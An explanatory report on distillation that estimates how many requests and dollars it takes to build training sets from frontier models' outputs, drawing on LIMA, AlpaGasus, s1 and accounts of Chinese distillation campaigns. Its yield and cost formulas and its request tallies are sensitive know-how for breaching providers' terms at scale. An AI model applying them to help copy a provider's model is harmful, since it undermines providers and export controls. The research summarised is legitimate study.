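# How Many Frontier Model Outputs It Takes to Train a Rival Model

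## What does it mean to train on a frontier model's outputs, and how is the amount counted?

A frontier model is one of the most capable language models available at a given time, such as the current versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Most customers can use these models only through a paid service, sending requests and receiving text while the model stays on the company's machines. A developer can save that text and use it to train a different model, a practice called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model that learns from them is called the student.

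AI companies routinely distil their own models. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into Gemini Flash models to offer customers something faster and cheaper. Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that academics also distil commercial models, mostly without objection. The dispute is over developers who breach a provider's terms of service by training competing models on its outputs.

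The number of outputs such a developer needs matters for export controls and for the providers' business. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve a lead in computing power, and Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of high-end AI computing at about 74 percent and the Chinese share at 14 percent. Distillation gives Chinese developers some of the benefit of American computing despite the controls. It also makes it harder for providers to recover their training costs, since customers pay for capabilities they cannot get elsewhere. Sources disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. In a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a US official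 called industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Later that month, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cited an unnamed source who blamed safeguards against distillation for part of the delay to a flagship model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Usage limits might work when a given purpose takes hundreds of millions of requests, but they can do little when a few thousand are enough.

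### The stages of training and where outputs enter

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a large body of text, including much of the public internet, and learns to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and providers usually charge by the token. Pretraining supplies facts, vocabulary and general competence, but the resulting model mostly continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains it further to reproduce example responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a model that has been through SFT can solve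 more of the problems in reinforcement learning and so learns from harder ones.

Developers can use a stronger model's outputs at each stage of training. In pretraining, these may be synthetic text, which a model generates on request. The stronger model can also process existing data, and Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* describes developers using it to clean datasets and score their quality. When used this way, the model may read a long document and return only a judgment of its quality, so the developer pays for a lot of text but gets very little new training material.

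Copying is most direct in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The simplest training example is a question with its answer. A reasoning trace adds the step-by-step text that the teacher writes before answering. The record of an agent run is longer still. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt its behaviour. The record of a coding agent at work therefore contains the files it opened, the commands it ran, the error messages it received and the corrections it made. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, considers distillation a key step in SFT and the late pretraining next to it. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* puts typical SFT datasets at around a million prompts with high-quality responses.

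Reinforcement learning is different because the student has to produce its own attempts, and the teacher's text cannot replace them. The teacher can still supply the tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that one goal of the campaigns Anthropic detected was to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. The teacher can also write tests that check a program automatically, or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring a response. It can compare two responses to the same prompt, which gives a preference pair. A developer can use many such pairs to train a reward model, which then scores new responses without further calls to the teacher. Or the developer can call the teacher during training to score every attempt. A strong grader might be worth having because, as CNAS points out, any program can verify that 1 + 2 = 3,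 but judging whether a whole codebase has been translated correctly into another programming language takes a very capable model. Lambert doubts that developers make much use of the strongest models as graders, because the grades are messy and too expensive.

These uses differ in how often the result of one request can be reused. A developer can store an answer, a rubric or a preference pair and use it again in later training runs. A live grade applies to one attempt by one version of the student, so the number of requests grows with every further attempt.

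### Word probabilities and sampled text

"Distillation" has an older, stricter sense that goes back to work by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google in 2015. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and strict distillation trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to token w and q(w) is the student's, training reduces the sum over all tokens of p(w) × log[p(w)/q(w)], which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The teacher's probabilities are more informative than a single correct answer because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely.

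This method requires access that proprietary services rarely give. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) calls it white-box distillation, in contrast to black-box distillation, where the developer has only the text the service returns. The usual black-box method is SFT on the teacher's responses. *SODA* (2026) writes the SFT objective as the average of −log q(y | x), where x is a prompt, y is the teacher's response and q(y | x) is the student's probability of producing that response.

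Averaged over many samples from the teacher, −log q equals the strict measure plus a constant that the student cannot affect. Training on sampled text therefore pushes the student towards the same target as strict distillation, but each sample is only one draw from the teacher's probabilities, whereas strict distillation uses all of them. Suppose the teacher gives a certain word a probability of 70 percent. A developer could learn this from one request if the service disclosed probabilities, but an estimate from 100 sampled words would still have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. In practice, developers spread their requests over many prompts and rely on the student to generalise, rather than trying to recover the probabilities at each point. From here on, "distillation" means this looser practice unless the text says otherwise.

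### Units and the two rules

Public discussion moves freely between several quantities that can differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

| Quantity | What it counts | Relation to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept examples | Outputs that survive filtering and enter the training set | Usually fewer than requests |
| Requests | Calls to the teacher, which companies often call "exchanges" | The basic unit |
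| Tokens | Text that the teacher processes and produces | From hundreds to many thousands per request |
| Agent runs | Complete records of work with tools | Many requests per run |
| Accounts | Registrations through which requests pass | Any number of requests, up to the provider's cap |

In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 per account, but did not report how many examples were kept. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, US security agencies warned in September 2026 of "billions of tokens across millions of interactions".

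To get from a training set to the requests behind it, one needs the yield, which is the number of kept examples divided by the requests made to obtain them:

requests = (kept examples ÷ yield) + requests spent on grading and sorting

Cost then follows from the length of the requests:

cost = requests × tokens per request × price per token

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and keeps 40 percent of what the teacher returns, so it must request 25,000 solutions. It also asks the teacher to check each one, which brings the total to 50,000 requests. If each solution takes 8,000 tokens at $10 per million, the solutions cost $2,000. If each check takes 9,000 tokens, nearly all of them input, at an average of $2 per million, the checks cost $450. The total is $2,450, or about 25 cents per kept example. If the developer could check the final answers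 with its own software, it would need half as many requests but save less than a fifth of the money. If the teacher still did the checking and the yield fell to 10 percent, the same 10,000 examples would take 200,000 requests and cost $9,800.

Agent runs need one more factor, the number of requests per run, because a run consists of many requests and a failed run wastes all of them. At 50 requests per run and a yield of 40 percent, 10,000 kept runs take 1.25 million requests. Tokens grow faster than requests because, in a common arrangement, each new request sends the whole history back to the teacher. A run of 50 steps that adds 1,000 tokens per step leaves a record of 50,000 tokens but makes the teacher process about 1.3 million. Providers often discount repeated text, which reduces the effect on price. With a live grader, the first term of the request rule is zero and every request counts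 as grading.

A training set can also contain more examples than the number of original answers requested. The Reuters investigation describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual training examples. Some developers also hold outputs they never requested. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that Chinese laboratories buy transcripts of other people's sessions from resellers of access to American models.

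Comparing quantities from different rows of the table can easily mislead. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and so converts Anthropic's 16 million exchanges into 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this total with an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that the SFT data for R1, the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, came to 6.4 billion tokens. It concludes that even a third of the total would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude", but the factor is about 8 to 21. The comparison also sets everything the teacher returned against only what a developer kept. And the three companies did not take equal shares. At Lambert's rate, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens,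 less than R1's set.

### Query budget and data budget

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) distinguishes two limits on a developer, the query budget (the total number of calls it can make to the teacher) and the data budget (the number of distinct prompts it has available). If the query budget is larger, the developer can send the same prompt several times and keep the best response, but if the data budget is larger, it has to choose which prompts to use. The 25,000 solution requests in the example above could cover 25,000 problems once each or 5,000 problems five times each. Either way, the developer might keep 10,000 solutions, but in the second case they would cover at most 5,000 different problems.

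The query budget depends on the developer's money, the provider's caps and the developer's skill in getting around them. The data budget is limited by the supply of good prompts, and finding or writing these is costly at scale according to Libon and colleagues and "often the hardest part" of building an SFT set today according to Lambert. A provider that halves a developer's query budget may therefore achieve little if the developer was already sending each of its few good prompts several times.

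### Why a count needs a student, a skill and a gain

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows that the number of outputs explains little by itself. The researchers trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, the model scored 0.76 percent before training, 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on the larger models' reasoning traces. The traces helped much less on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the score rose from 1 percent to 11 percent with answers alone and to between 12 and 16 percent with traces.

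The effect of training on a frontier model's outputs also depends on the student's starting point. A score below 1 percent on school problems probably means the model was not producing answers in the form the test expected, and part of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning to set out a solution at all. A student that already reasons well cannot make that easy gain. Lambert expects SFT on a frontier model's outputs to help most in a domain new to the student, such as research-level physics. More outputs from a stronger teacher can even do harm. He reports that open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, that a smaller model often teaches better, and that some teachers unexpectedly leave the student worse than before.

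A figure is usable only if it is reported with the student model's identity, the number of examples kept, the number of requests made to get them, and the student's score on a stated test before and after training. Reports about commercial models almost never contain all of this. Anthropic says that distillation in its own research gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives neither the number of exchanges nor the size of the gains. CNAS points out that measuring the effect on a commercial model directly would require a developer to train the same model twice under identical conditions, with and without the teacher's data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and they can't infer the effect from benchmark scores. Chinese models come closer to American ones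 on software and science tests than on abstract puzzles, but we would expect that pattern whether their developers had distilled those skills or simply spent more of their own effort on them.

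## Can a thousand examples teach a model to follow instructions?

In early 2023, developers taught pretrained models to follow instructions using sometimes millions of examples, often followed by reinforcement learning on human preferences. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) tested how much of that work mattered by fine-tuning LLaMa 65B, a pretrained model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning.

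### Where LIMA's examples came from

People wrote nearly all of the examples. Zhou and colleagues took 400 questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites, 200 articles from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit forum where users write to a given premise. They picked 50 more examples from a research collection of language tasks and wrote the last 200 prompts and answers themselves. They selected the Stack Exchange answers largely by community votes, then used automatic filters to remove those that were too short, too long or in the first person. They wrote their own answers in one consistent tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The whole set held about 750,000 tokens.

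LIMA's training data therefore required no frontier requests. The project shows that 1,000 kept examples can be enough for one strong student and one kind of test. But it has no yield in the sense of the request rule, so it can't be used to estimate how many requests a developer would need to get 1,000 equally good examples from a frontier model. LIMA relied on human effort instead of requests. For example, the team used 200 of wikiHow's more than 240,000 moderated articles.

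For the main test, crowd workers saw a prompt with two answers, one from LIMA and one from another model, and picked the better one or called it a draw. Over 300 prompts, they judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the answer from GPT-4 in 43 percent of cases, Claude in 46 percent, Google's Bard in 58 percent, and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65 percent, all in their April 2023 versions. These percentages include draws, so LIMA didn't necessarily beat Bard more often than it lost. Bard's answer was better 42 percent of the time. The comparison with Alpaca 65B is more informative because the two models share a base and differ mainly in their training data. The researchers tuned Alpaca 65B on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, and the raters still tended to prefer LIMA.

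The team then varied the training data, using a smaller LLaMa with 7 billion parameters and asking ChatGPT to grade each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, although the two sources differ in other ways. Making the training set as much as 16 times larger brought no improvement. People usually cite this last result, but it is narrow because the extra examples all came from the same source as the first ones, and a helpfulness grade may not reflect a gain in mathematics or programming.

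Adding a few examples of a kind missing from the training set did help. Trained without dialogues, LIMA failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Adding six examples with formatting requirements, such as a product page with set headings, also greatly improved the model's answers to other requests for structured text. Both tests were small, and the researchers judged the results themselves.

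### Does fine-tuning teach style or ability?

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough. The dialogue result fits this well, since 30 conversations can hardly have taught a model to converse from nothing.

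In the same month, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested the idea on outputs from ChatGPT, a proprietary model. They gathered about 50,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. All of this was already public, so they collected it without querying ChatGPT. They then trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 300,000 to 150 million tokens.

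Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The comparison excluded programming and non-English prompts because the raters could not check them reliably. The same students scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on standard tests covering exam questions (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and short programs (HumanEval).

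The students' imitation of ChatGPT's style explains much of the gap. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13 percent of the time, and the student trained on 150 million tokens did so 81 percent of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83 percent of the time. The students picked up an authoritative tone even faster, using it in 57 percent of answers before training and 99 percent after 20 million tokens. They sounded like ChatGPT but lacked its knowledge, and raters who did not check the facts mistook their answers for ChatGPT's.

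Training on a narrow task with outputs from the same teacher worked better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT a handful of factual questions with answers, asked it for more like them, and built a set of 6,000 examples. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions.

| Student | Before training | After broad ChatGPT data | After 6,000 targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
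| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. With 6,000 short examples, the 13B student closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the answer format, because the test accepts only exact matches and the answers in the targeted set were a few words long. The ten seed questions also came from the benchmark's validation set. The experiment still shows how much the choice of prompts matters, since the far larger broad set lowered the score.

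Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broadly matching ChatGPT would take an enormous and far more diverse dataset, and that a better base model was the surer way to improve. Their data came from a 2023 chatbot, whose answers lacked the long reasoning traces that accounted for most of the difference on GSM8K in *The Distillation Game*. Their result therefore applies to ordinary chat answers, not to distillation in general.

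LIMA's main evidence was also the approval of raters, so the same doubt applies to it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this directly in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with solutions. The LIMA-trained model scored 14.7 percent on GSM8K, and the mathematics-trained model scored 46.5 percent. When GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA study's judging prompt, however, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the other's 0.24 percent. On questions that require several facts in sequence, the specially trained model was both more accurate and preferred by the judge.

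One could reply that the LIMA-trained copy knew the mathematics and only lacked the format the test expects. The researchers' analysis of wrong answers makes this unlikely to be the whole story. Errors of format had mostly gone after 100 examples, whereas errors of reasoning kept falling through 1,000 and on to the full set of about 7,500. Across mathematics, programming, multi-step questions and instruction following, they found that scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples:

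P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here P is the score, D is the number of examples, and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, doubling the examples would raise a score by about 19 percent of its value, and doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples. The law was fitted to sets of at most 10,000 examples, and it can't hold indefinitely because no score can pass 100 percent.

The hypothesis seems right about style but wrong about how well a model trained on a small set can score. A hundred examples may be enough to teach the student how to format an answer, but on reasoning tasks it keeps improving with more examples, up to the largest sets anyone has tried.

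### Three examples in the prompt

A developer can get part of LIMA's effect without any training. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that places three carefully written question-and-answer pairs before each new question to a base model. The added text came to 1,011 tokens. On the paper's own test, the pretrained Mistral-7B scored 4.63 with this prompt, while Mistral's own instruction-tuned version scored 4.44.

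Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison on more models in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). They used MT-Bench, an established test in which each question has a follow-up. The scores below run from 1 to 10, and "tuned" means the developer's own finished version of the model.

| Base model | First question, prompt only | First question, tuned | Follow-up, prompt only | Follow-up, tuned |
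|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting came close to tuning on the first question, especially with the older model, but fell far behind on the follow-up. Giving Llama-3.1-8B two-turn examples instead of single questions raised its follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the tuned version's 7.73. As with LIMA's 30 dialogues, examples of conversation improved the model's performance in conversation.

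Zhao and colleagues also found that some of URIAL's apparent gain came from a generation setting. With no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first question when it always chose the most probable next token, and the three examples raised this only to 7.00. The content of the examples mattered too. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with six correct question-answer pairs in the prompt, but 2.13 when the researchers matched each question with another question's answer. If the examples taught only style, so large a drop would be unexpected, since the prompt still contained the same well-written answers.

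The study compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same sets of examples, ranging from 3 to 4,000. With good examples, the two methods scored almost the same on the first question, but fine-tuning did clearly better on the second. Prompting alone stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples. So a developer who wants a single competent reply from a base model may need a few dozen good examples, and a few thousand begin to help when users continue the conversation.

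### A proprietary model as the filter

LIMA relied on people to choose its examples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead in *AlpaGasus*. They started with the Alpaca set, 52,002 examples written by an older OpenAI model, and asked ChatGPT to score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 5. They kept the 9,229 examples (17.7 percent) that scored at least 4.5 and trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on them.

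GPT-4, as judge, preferred the models trained on the 9,229 filtered examples to those trained on all 52,002 Alpaca examples on four sets of test prompts. Three human raters compared the 13B models on 160 prompts and gave the filtered version 63 wins, 64 draws and 33 losses. Models trained on a random selection of 9,000 examples did much worse than those trained on the filtered set, so the gain came from the choice of examples. The number of filtered examples still mattered, since models trained on 3,000 or 6,000 of them did worse than those trained on all 9,229, and it took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set.

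Filtering hurt the models' knowledge and rarer skills. On MMLU the 13B model scored 46.1 percent with the filtered set and 47.9 with the full one, and the 7B model showed a similar loss. The filtered 7B model also showed no advantage in skills such as coding. Chen and colleagues traced the coding result to the filter, which applied the same quality threshold to every subject and removed 88 percent of an already small set of coding examples, leaving only 85.

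The filtered set took more requests than its size suggests, because ChatGPT had to grade all 52,002 examples to find 9,229. If each original answer also took its own request, the total would be 104,004 requests, or about 11 for each kept example. At the same yield, building a set the size of LIMA's from a proprietary teacher would take roughly 5,600 answers and as many grades to keep 1,000 examples. At 750 tokens per example and $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $42. A stronger teacher wastes fewer requests, though the same filter was strict even with GPT-4. It kept 13,721 of a set of GPT-4 answers to Alpaca's instructions, or about 26 percent if that set was the same size as the original.

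Later work suggests that a developer can often choose training examples without a frontier model to grade them. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compared methods of choosing examples from Tülu 3, an open set of 939,344 instructions and responses, by training the 2024 base model Qwen-2.5-7B on the selections. Simple rules such as selection by length, which require no requests to a frontier model, did surprisingly well against more elaborate methods.

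### Newer base models and the limits of small sets

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* and tested it on models released in 2025. They look for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can call the pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or an adapter, which is a small set of extra model weights. If a short program is enough, the pretrained model must already contain most of what the task requires. They count LIMA as evidence for the hypothesis, along with s1 and LIMO, which applied similarly small training sets to mathematical reasoning.

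Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that very short programs could raise scores substantially. With a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, the pretrained Olmo 3 32B reached 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without a program, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes raised Olmo's score to 78.4 percent, and much larger ones added little. Prompts gave modest gains with very few bits, compressed training examples gave larger gains, and the longest programs used adapters. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey precise constraints that software can verify, scores peaked at a little over 1.25 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues by making the target score part of the definition, since a short program can bring a model to a high score even when the highest score needs a much longer one.

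A short program may still have taken many queries to produce, because the researchers count only the length of the finished program, not the data and search behind it. A one-megabyte adapter, for example, may have needed an entire dataset to train. Their figures support the claim that pretraining supplies most of the ability, but they can't be converted into a number of requests.

The same study shows how much full post-training still helps a model follow precise constraints. The best IFEval score the researchers got from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 49.6 percent, compared with 70.5 percent from the version that had been through its developers' complete post-training. That post-training included IFEval's training data, which may explain part of the difference. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes the model's predecessor, whose base version beat rivals of similar size but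 fell behind their finished versions when tuned on existing public instruction sets. Its developers responded by building SmolTalk, a new collection with separate sets for constraints, rewriting and summarising.

Neither adding examples nor choosing them carefully has reliably helped when the base model knows the subject poorly. *IKS-Instruct* (2026) built an instruction set on Indian knowledge systems and found that expanding it to 20,000 noisy examples did not improve on a smaller version. Cutting the set to 7,130 carefully chosen examples did not raise the judge's scores either. In *KnowsLM* (2025), a model trained on 500 to 2,000 records adopted the intended poetic tone but struggled to produce the exact phrases. The hypothesis predicts this result, which means that a developer who wants specific content from a teacher should not expect to get it from a set of LIMA's size.

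Specialised skills need larger training sets, even after heavy cuts. The original TableLlama, a model for answering questions about tables, learned from 2 million examples. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025), researchers matched or beat it in most tests with 107,000 examples, about 5 percent as many, starting from newer models that already followed instructions. That is still more than a hundred times as many as LIMA used.

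## Can a thousand worked solutions teach a model to reason?

Raghavendra and colleagues found that reasoning scores kept rising as they added training examples, but the mathematics solutions they used were only a few lines long. DeepSeek's R1 produces traces of thousands of tokens and uses many of them to check results and abandon approaches that fail. In early 2025 several groups reported that training on about 1,000 such traces could bring an ordinary chat model close to the reasoning models of the day on competition mathematics.

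### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites, and most of the rest came from competitions, olympiads and exams. The team added 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews.

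They sent the questions to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which at the time returned its reasoning trace along with the answer. They then dropped every question that had run into an error in a model service, which left 54,116. Removing questions with formatting faults, such as references to missing images, left 51,581. Two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then attempted the questions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with a reference solution. The team dropped every question that either model could solve, which left 24,496.

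In the final selection step, Claude sorted questions by subject. The team took 384 examples directly from sources it trusted, including past exam questions that Gemini had answered correctly. A program chose the rest by picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, strongly favoring long traces. The final 1,000 examples cover 50 subjects and contain 4.7 million tokens, or about 4,700 each.

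The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the two models used in the difficulty filter. SFT took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 hard school mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The student solved 26.7 percent of them before training and 50.0 percent after. Its score also rose from 84.0 to 92.6 percent on 500 problems from MATH, and from 49.0 to 56.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

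The team then raised some scores without further training by making the model think for longer. Whenever it tried to finish, their software removed the marker that ends the reasoning and added the word "Wait". In one example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question after being made to continue and finds three. Four such extensions raised its AIME 2024 score to 56.7 percent, close to the Gemini teacher's 60.0 percent. They also added two points on GPQA but lowered the MATH score by a fraction of a point. The paper's headline scores, 56.7 on AIME, 93.0 on MATH and 59.6 on GPQA, use the best number of extensions for each test. With those settings, the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on both mathematics tests but was well behind its 73.3 on GPQA.

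Small differences on AIME mean little, because one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Published scores for the same model also vary. *s1* reports 26.7 percent for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on AIME 2024, while a later study that averaged 16 runs reports 17.5. For DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, *s1* lists 72.6 percent in one place and 58.3 in another. The s1 model also scored much lower on the newer AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, solving 26.7 percent of problems as trained and 36.7 percent with four extensions.

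### How many requests the thousand examples took

The paper and its appendix contain enough detail to estimate the number of requests. The low count below assumes that each step handled only the questions that survived the previous one. The high count assumes that Claude graded and sorted all 59,029 questions. This is plausible because the instructions in the project's code repository, simplescaling (2025), put the filtering last, and Muennighoff and colleagues describe sorting "each question" by subject.

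| Step | Model called | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the traces | Gemini Flash Thinking | 59,029 | 59,029 |
| Grading the two Qwen models' attempts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 103,162 | 118,058 |
| Sorting questions by subject | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24,496 | 59,029 |
| Grading the final 1,000 answers | Claude 3.7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 187,687 | 237,116 |

The 1,000 examples therefore took between 188 and 237 requests each, compared with about 11 for each example in *AlpaGasus*. Neither total includes retries after failed calls. Choosing the past exam questions also required checking Gemini's answers, which could have added as many as about 13,000 gradings. The Qwen models' attempts don't count, since anyone can run those models on their own machines.

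Grading and sorting made up more than two thirds of the requests, but the traces used far more text per request. Gemini's traces averaged 3,600 tokens, or about 212 million in total. At the $10 per million tokens assumed earlier, they would cost about $2,100, including $47 for the traces in the final set.

A developer could build a similar set with fewer requests to frontier models. The difficulty filter needs only each question, its reference solution and the open models' attempts, so it could run before any request to Gemini. If the same share of questions survived, the traces would take about 28,000 requests instead of 59,029. Software could also check many of the mathematical answers, which would remove most of the Claude gradings. Requesting a trace for every remaining question would be harder to avoid, because the final selection depends on trace length.

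### What the discarded traces bought

To test whether the selection mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same student on other sets drawn from the same pool. They capped every model's thinking at around 30,000 tokens in this comparison, which changes some scores slightly. All figures are percentages.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
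| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| s1's 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On AIME, random selection did much worse than s1's selection, and training on the whole pool did little better than s1's selection while using 394 hours of chip time instead of 7. Both results are uncertain. Random selection trailed by four problems, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 26.7 points. For the whole pool, the interval runs from 13.3 points worse than s1's selection to 20 points better, so the experiment can't rule out a large benefit from more data. The selection rule also favoured past AIME questions, so some of its advantage may come from similarity to the test, even though the team removed overlapping questions.

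Two later studies found much less benefit from careful selection. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained the same student on subsets of a public collection of R1's solutions to mathematics problems. Choosing problems similar to the test problems, rather than at random, changed accuracy by only about one point. *NaturalThoughts*, a 2025 Meta study by Li, Emad and colleagues, trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either 1,000 random examples from its own collection or s1's examples. The model scored 57.8 percent on MATH with the random examples and 59.4 percent with s1's. On GPQA Diamond the scores were nearly equal, at 37.1 and 36.9 percent.

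The difference in pools probably explains the disagreement. The *s1* pool contained crossword clues with traces of about 700 tokens and questions from school and law admission tests with traces of about 1,200, so a random draw from it includes many short, easy examples. Sun and colleagues drew from long R1 traces on mathematics alone and had already removed the wrong solutions. When they trained on the 1,000 shortest traces instead, or on Gemini's traces for s1's questions, the student did worse. A developer seems to need careful selection when the pool is mixed, but to be able to skip most of it when the teacher writes long traces and the questions are already suitable.

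The examples also have to be complete. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited training texts to 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74 percent of them, the student scored 30.0 percent on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0. Correct answers mattered much less. Claude graded only 53.6 percent of the answers in s1's training set as correct, and the team concluded that the student was learning patterns of reasoning rather than facts or results.

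### Using the same questions again

In February 2025, the same team released s1.1. They kept s1's 1,000 questions, had R1 write new traces for them, and trained the same student model in the same way. Without being forced to think longer, s1.1 scored 56.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 50.0 on AIME 2025, nearly double s1's 26.7 on the 2025 exam. The team thinks R1's longer traces explain the gain. Forcing s1.1 to think longer added nothing on either exam, probably because R1's traces already contain a lot of rechecking.

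Apart from retries, s1.1 needed 1,000 requests for traces, compared with the 188,000 or more behind s1. The questions only had to be selected once and are now public, so another developer could send them to any teacher that shows its reasoning. At 10,000 tokens per trace and $10 per million tokens, the set would cost about $100. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that human experts could even write 1,000 traces, which would remove the need for a teacher model.

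Changing the teacher does not always help, since the team got worse results with Claude 3.7 than with R1 on the same questions. The public questions also become less useful as students improve, because the team chose them for being too hard for two particular Qwen models.

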